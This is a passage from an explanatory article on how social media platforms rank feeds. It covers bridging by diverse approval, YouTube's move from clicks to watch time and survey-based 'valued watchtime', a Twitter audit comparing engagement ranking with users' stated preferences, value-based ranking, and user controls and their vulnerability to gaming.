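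These results suggest that diverse approval is a better sign of a good comment than the number of replies. They don't show whether arguments became friendlier or people wrote differently when Facebook moved comments with diverse approval up. Stray and colleagues ran the closest public test on posts, the Diverse Approval ranking, but it used a language model's predictions instead of real votes.

Ranking a whole feed this way is harder than choosing which notes to show. Raters in Community Notes answer a direct question, whereas most actions in a feed are ambiguous. A post that starts a fight draws replies from both sides, so a system that counted replies as approval would promote the fights it was meant to discourage. Likes are a clearer sign of approval, but people on X mostly like posts that match their own values. Ovadya and Thorburn leave open whether enough political posts win approval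 from both sides for ranking them higher to make much difference.

A platform can add bridging to its formula without replacing the rest of it. Suppose a post's score is its total likes plus b times the likes from the side that gave fewer. A post with 100 likes from the left and none from the right scores 100 whatever b is, while a post with 30 likes from each side scores 60 + 30b. The one-sided post leads 100 to 90 when b is 1, but trails 100 to 120 when b is 2.

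### Blandness and the status quo

Posts can most easily please both left and right by avoiding politics. Ovadya and Thorburn worry that diverse approval could reward cat memes and puppy videos, and they ask what "bridging-bait" would look like. Facebook's page farms may already be posting it. Their pictures of log cabins and "first cakes" that don't exist presumably appeal to people of every party, so applying a bridging score to the whole feed could give the farms' operators even more reach.

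A platform can avoid much of this by first deciding how much politics a user sees, as it does now, and then using diverse approval only to choose among political posts. A puppy video would gain nothing from its broad appeal, and a fair account of an abortion bill could outrank an insulting one. Posters could still write empty appeals to unity, so the platform would need another signal for substance, such as whether readers say they learned something.

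Community Notes offers mixed evidence that bridging works on contested subjects. Wojcik and colleagues reported that in practice bridging produced high-quality notes on contentious political and health topics. But the most contested false claims often get no note. Similarly, a feed that uses bridging could rank a well-supported post low because one side dislikes its conclusion.

A related objection is that bridging protects the status quo. Movements for change often begin by angering people, and a ranking that requires opponents' approval could keep a movement's posts from spreading. Left and right can also share a prejudice against a minority, and a post expressing it might then score well. Ovadya and Thorburn accept that bridging may need further constraints for such cases. They also point out that every system for directing attention influences behaviour, so the existing rankings are not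 neutral either.

That is a good reason not to treat engagement ranking as the natural default, but it doesn't resolve the concern about minorities. With a modest bridging weight, a protest movement could still reach its supporters and anyone else likely to engage with it. A small ethnic or religious group faces a different problem if the platform represents each person's viewpoint by a single number, as Community Notes does. Its members may be scattered along the left–right scale, so the model can't capture the fact that nearly all of them object to a post that both parties like. Adding dimensions could help, but only if enough members of the group rate posts for the model to detect the pattern.

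## Ranking by what users say they want

A platform can ask ordinary users direct questions, as X does with raters in Community Notes, and rank posts and videos by the answers. YouTube turned to such surveys after finding flaws in clicks and viewing time as signals.

### From clicks to minutes watched

In 2011 YouTube relied largely on clicks to choose which videos to suggest beside the one playing, and it favoured videos filmed as replies to others. In June 2012 LA Weekly described how Megan Lee Heart, one of a group of creators known as "reply girls", took advantage of both rules. She posted up to ten replies a day to popular videos, with thumbnails that showed her cleavage and sometimes a neon arrow pointing at it. Her main channel reached 47 million views, worth roughly $2,000 per million. Many viewers felt tricked and said so in the comments. According to *Is the YouTube Animation Algorithm-Friendly?*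 (Ribes, 2020), YouTube's system counted those angry comments in the videos' favour. WNYC Studios reported that reply girls also copied the original video's tags, so their own videos looked related to it.

In March 2012 YouTube began to favour videos that people kept watching over those they clicked on and abandoned. YouTube said that adding viewing time to its recommendations immediately cut views by 20%. The change weakened reply videos but did not remove them. Alejandra Gaitan, the best-known reply girl, told the Daily Dot that her videos now stayed in the sidebar for one to five hours instead of one or two days.

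Watch time is harder to gain by deception than clicks are, because viewers who feel cheated leave. But ranking by watch time can reward longer videos. Someone who watches 40% of a 20-minute video adds eight minutes, while someone who finishes a four-minute video adds only four. In a 2012 post, YouTube told creators that some were already making videos longer to gain watch time, and others were making them shorter so that more viewers would reach the end. It said neither approach was sure to work, because the ranking took into account the total time people spent on YouTube, including the videos they watched next.

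Digiday later found that both individual creators and media companies were still making longer videos anyway. Total viewing also grew by 50% a year, according to figures YouTube gave for Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Tubefilter's *Little Dot’s new data digs into YouTube viewer habits across video lengths* (2026) reports that in one studio's data, a two-hour video earned on average 100 times as much as a 20-minute one. The two-hour video is only six times as long, so much of the difference must come from something else, such as extra advertising breaks or the studio saving its best material for long videos.

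Animators had more trouble adapting, because their films are short and slow to make. Ribes studied 25 animation channels and found that average output rose from about 9 videos per channel in 2011 (28 videos from three channels) to about 33 in 2012 (229 from seven). He argues that the new ranking pushed animators toward simpler drawing and quicker formats, such as animated vlogs and films made with video-game graphics. That is plausible, but three channels are a very small base for comparison. He also chose channels that were prominent in 2019, so the sample leaves out animators who gave up.

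### Turning a few ratings into a prediction for everyone

People can spend a long time on videos they later regret watching. In 2019 Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not settled how it would work. Two years later the company described "valued watchtime", which counts only the time people spend on videos they rate four or five stars out of five. A simplified example shows how this can change the order:

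| Video | Average minutes watched | Viewers giving 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two celebrities quarrel | 12 | 40% | 4.8 |
| How to repair a bicycle | 8 | 80% | 6.4 |

The quarrel wins on minutes and the repair lesson wins on valued minutes. As Facebook does with its "worth your time" survey, YouTube has to predict most of the ratings. Platforms that do this generally follow the same steps:

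1. The platform shows a short survey to a small sample of users.
2. It stores each answer with what it knows about the user and the item, such as the topic and whether the user pressed "like".
3. It trains a model to find patterns that connect those facts with the answers.
4. It keeps some answers out of the training and checks how well the model predicts them.
5. The model then estimates an answer for every user and item, and the estimate enters the ranking score like any other prediction.

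The predictions are rough. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its models' predictions typically have a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers. If ratings and predictions both follow a bell curve, a model this weak picks the better of two random posts only about 56% of the time. It is more useful when the platform has many posts to choose from. The 10% of posts with the highest predicted ratings would be rated about 0.35 standard deviations above average, a worthwhile gain across a whole feed.

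The answers also depend on how the platform words the question. Workshop participants said that asking people whether a post angers them gets different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, hardly anyone chooses less than four, which may be why one YouTube survey offered choices from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding". Platforms try different wordings to find one whose answers match their existing measures of quality. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a company could use this method to find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion.

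YouTube notes that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming the Earth is flat, so satisfaction doesn't show that a video is accurate. It therefore uses separate models, trained on human evaluators' judgments, to demote what it calls borderline content even when viewers are satisfied with it. YouTube says this led to a 70% drop in US viewing of borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to.

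### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

The most detailed public comparison of engagement with stated preference comes from Milli and colleagues. In February 2023 they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users: the first ten that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten newest from accounts the person followed. The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which set each came from. The table gives the effect of the engagement ranking compared with the newest tweets, in standard deviations:

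| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility to a political out-group | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

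Participants slightly preferred the tweets Twitter had picked, but they liked its political picks less than the political tweets in the chronological set. This makes it hard to argue that the ranking favored angry tweets because people wanted them. Because the same people rated both sets, differences between users can't explain the result. The researchers found a similar pattern when they had GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and politics instead.

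Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same 20 or so tweets. For each tweet, they had asked whether the person wanted to see tweets like it, and scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. The ten highest-scoring tweets made up the new feed, with ties broken at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed was happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile.

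However, the fall in hostility came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The new feed did not significantly change how readers felt about either side, compared with Twitter's ranking. People got a more pleasant feed partly by seeing less of their opponents, which might over time make them more hostile or more ignorant of what opponents think.

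Ranking hostile tweets below others with the same rating reduced this problem. Suppose a reader says "yes" to three tweets, a fair argument from each side and an insult from their own, and the feed has room for two. Random tie-breaking would keep the insult two times in three, but this rule always keeps the two fair arguments. When Milli and colleagues tried it, hostility fell a lot and readers did not see more content from their own side. The rule only affects ties, but these are common on a three-point scale.

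The results for these alternative feeds are less certain than the audit's. The researchers had registered the audit's hypotheses in advance, but not the analysis of the new feeds. They could also choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement. A platform can choose from thousands, which might include more civil posts from the other side. But the researchers used people's actual answers, while a platform would mostly have to rely on predictions, which with a correlation of 0.2 would capture only part of the improvement.

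### What platforms have learned about keeping users

Companies will hesitate to rank by stated preference if it drives people away. Cunningham and colleagues gathered evidence on this from the 18 people at their workshop and from published or leaked tests. Their evidence is strongest on engagement. Several platforms have kept a random group of users on a mostly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spend less time and return less often. The group at Twitter viewed about 38% fewer posts a day.

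There is also fairly good evidence that adding quality signals (scores for things like clickbait or informativeness) helps in the long run. Facebook removed many of these signals for a random group of users. After a month the group was slightly more active, seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years it was less active than everyone else. When YouTube ranked tabloid-style videos lower, watch time fell by 0.5% in three weeks and then recovered, and by three months it was higher than in a comparison group. A standard two-week test would have been misleading in both cases.

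Both were randomised comparisons, and their results agree. But the public knows of them through leaked documents, books and company statements, which give little detail and no margins of error. Companies are also more likely to publicise a quality measure that succeeded than one that lost users.

For surveys, the evidence in 2024 was mostly testimony. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were using them in ranking, and several said that at least one of their survey predictions went along with long-term retention, though others did not. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. (The practice is less common outside this group. The Knight-Georgetown Institute calls the use of surveys in recommendations "far from pervasive".)

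*Retentive Relevance* (2025) has since filled part of the gap with a survey measure that predicted whether people would return the next day better than engagement did, especially for users with little history on the platform. Engagement, retention and content quality all improved when a large platform added predictions of this measure to its ranking. According to the version published in 2026, the test lasted 14 days. The results are promising but could change with time, as they did for Facebook's quality signals, which looked harmful after twice as long but turned out to be helpful.

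### Ranking by users' values

Surveys usually ask about one item at a time. A platform could instead ask people what they value in general and look for those values in posts. Ziv Epstein's study found that X amplified posts that clashed with Democrats' values. In an article from Stanford University (2026), Epstein criticizes platforms for treating engagement as if it were the same as values.

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this with the same 19 basic values as Epstein's study. A language model again labelled the posts, and the user's priorities set a positive or negative weight for each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the resulting feed from X's own ranking of the same posts. They found the feeds harder to tell apart as they adjusted more values, though the difficulty eventually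 levelled off. Across 188 feeds, the new order was almost unrelated to X's, with an average rank correlation of 0.06, so two posts kept their relative order about 53% of the time.

*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) lets users choose from 78 values in a browser extension that re-ranks X as they read. In an experiment with 257 people, the longer list helped participants specify more precisely what they wanted. The software agreed with human raters about whether a value was present in 81% of cases, and its errors leave room for posters to use the language of a popular value in posts that don't express it.

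Ranking by values could also narrow a feed politically, even if the user never chooses posts by their politics. Democrats and Republicans differ on average in how much they value things like tradition and security, so promoting or demoting those values may filter out one party's posts as a side effect. The Twitter results make this a realistic concern, since people there favoured their own side when asked about single tweets. A user could counter it by choosing a value such as tolerance, but that relies on people wanting to hear from opponents.

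### Buttons, topic lists and plain language

Users can also give instructions directly. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" shows people a list of topics the system has inferred they like and lets them edit it. The feature started with short videos in October 2025, expanded to the Explore page in April 2026 and reached the main feed that June (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*). Facebook went further in October 2026 by letting users tell a chatbot what they want in their own words (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). It may also ask follow-up questions when someone marks a post "Interested" or "Not interested", which could help it learn whether the person was reacting to the topic, the tone or the poster.

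Facebook says these settings change recommendations in real time, but outsiders have not yet measured how much they do. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's older "Not Interested" button more carefully in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They trained automated accounts to receive videos on one topic, then copied their viewing histories to new accounts so they could compare different ways of asking for less of that topic from the same starting point. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed when accounts kept watching them, 16% when accounts skipped them, and 4.75%, about the level for an account with no history, when accounts pressed "Not Interested".

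So the button works well at first, contrary to what many users believe. Its main weakness is that people have to find it, since TikTok puts it in the Share menu or behind a long press on the video. The effect can also wear off. In a further test, some accounts stopped objecting and watched every video on the topic again. The table shows how often they then got significantly more of it than accounts that kept objecting:

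| Topic | After skipping videos | After "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

It makes sense for watching a topic again to have some effect, because people change their minds. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment and still not want more, and TikTok can't tell the two cases apart from viewing alone. A setting that lasted until the user switched it off would keep the earlier decision in force. The accounts also behaved more simply than people do, since each responded to one topic and objected to it every time, so real users may get weaker results.

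El Malki and colleagues had 15 Bluesky users build feeds by describing them in plain language. Participants found relevant posts and felt more in control, but the process took more effort than they were used to, and some struggled. In their feedback, participants favoured a mix of chosen and engagement-based feeds.

### Are surveys and controls harder to game?

As with Facebook's surveys, ratings are harder to fake than comments because the platform decides whom to ask. Suppose it surveys one view in every 10,000. An operator with 1,000 fake accounts can post 1,000 comments under a video, but if each account watches it once, the accounts will receive an average of 0.1 survey invitations in total. The operator would need about 100,000 views to submit ten fake ratings.

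Rare surveys also hurt honest posters with small audiences. At that rate, a video with 5,000 views has a 61% chance of getting no survey, so its ranking depends on a prediction. If that prediction relies partly on engagement, as Facebook's does, posters may still be able to game it. A platform can limit the damage by surveying fast-rising posts more often and giving actual ratings more weight than predicted ones.

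Personal controls are hard to abuse when they change only the user's own feed, because a coordinated group gains nothing by editing its own topic lists. Abuse becomes easier when a platform uses one person's "not interested" to rank posts for others. Posters can also imitate the topics users choose. If many people ask for more gardening, page farms have a reason to generate pictures of gardens, much as the reply girls copied popular tags.

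The larger problem with controls is that few people use them. Most platforms at the workshop said that a few percent of users or less use any control other than following accounts. Defaults matter a great deal. According to an internal Meta document, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default. One platform increased the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and prompting people to try them.

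Even rare signals can help if the platform learns from them. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it added predictions based on light negative feedback, such as the "X" in the corner of a post, its "worth your time" survey results improved by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%.

The people who respond may not be typical, though. Suppose half of a video's viewers liked it, and 2% of the satisfied viewers answer the survey but only 1% of the dissatisfied ones do. Two-thirds of the answers will be favourable. If every video had the same bias, the ranking would hardly change, but the bias probably varies, because a creator's fans may be keener to answer than people who stumbled on the video. Random sampling doesn't fix this, since people can still ignore the survey. Platforms also can't survey people who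 have already left, and these may include many of those most unhappy with their feeds.
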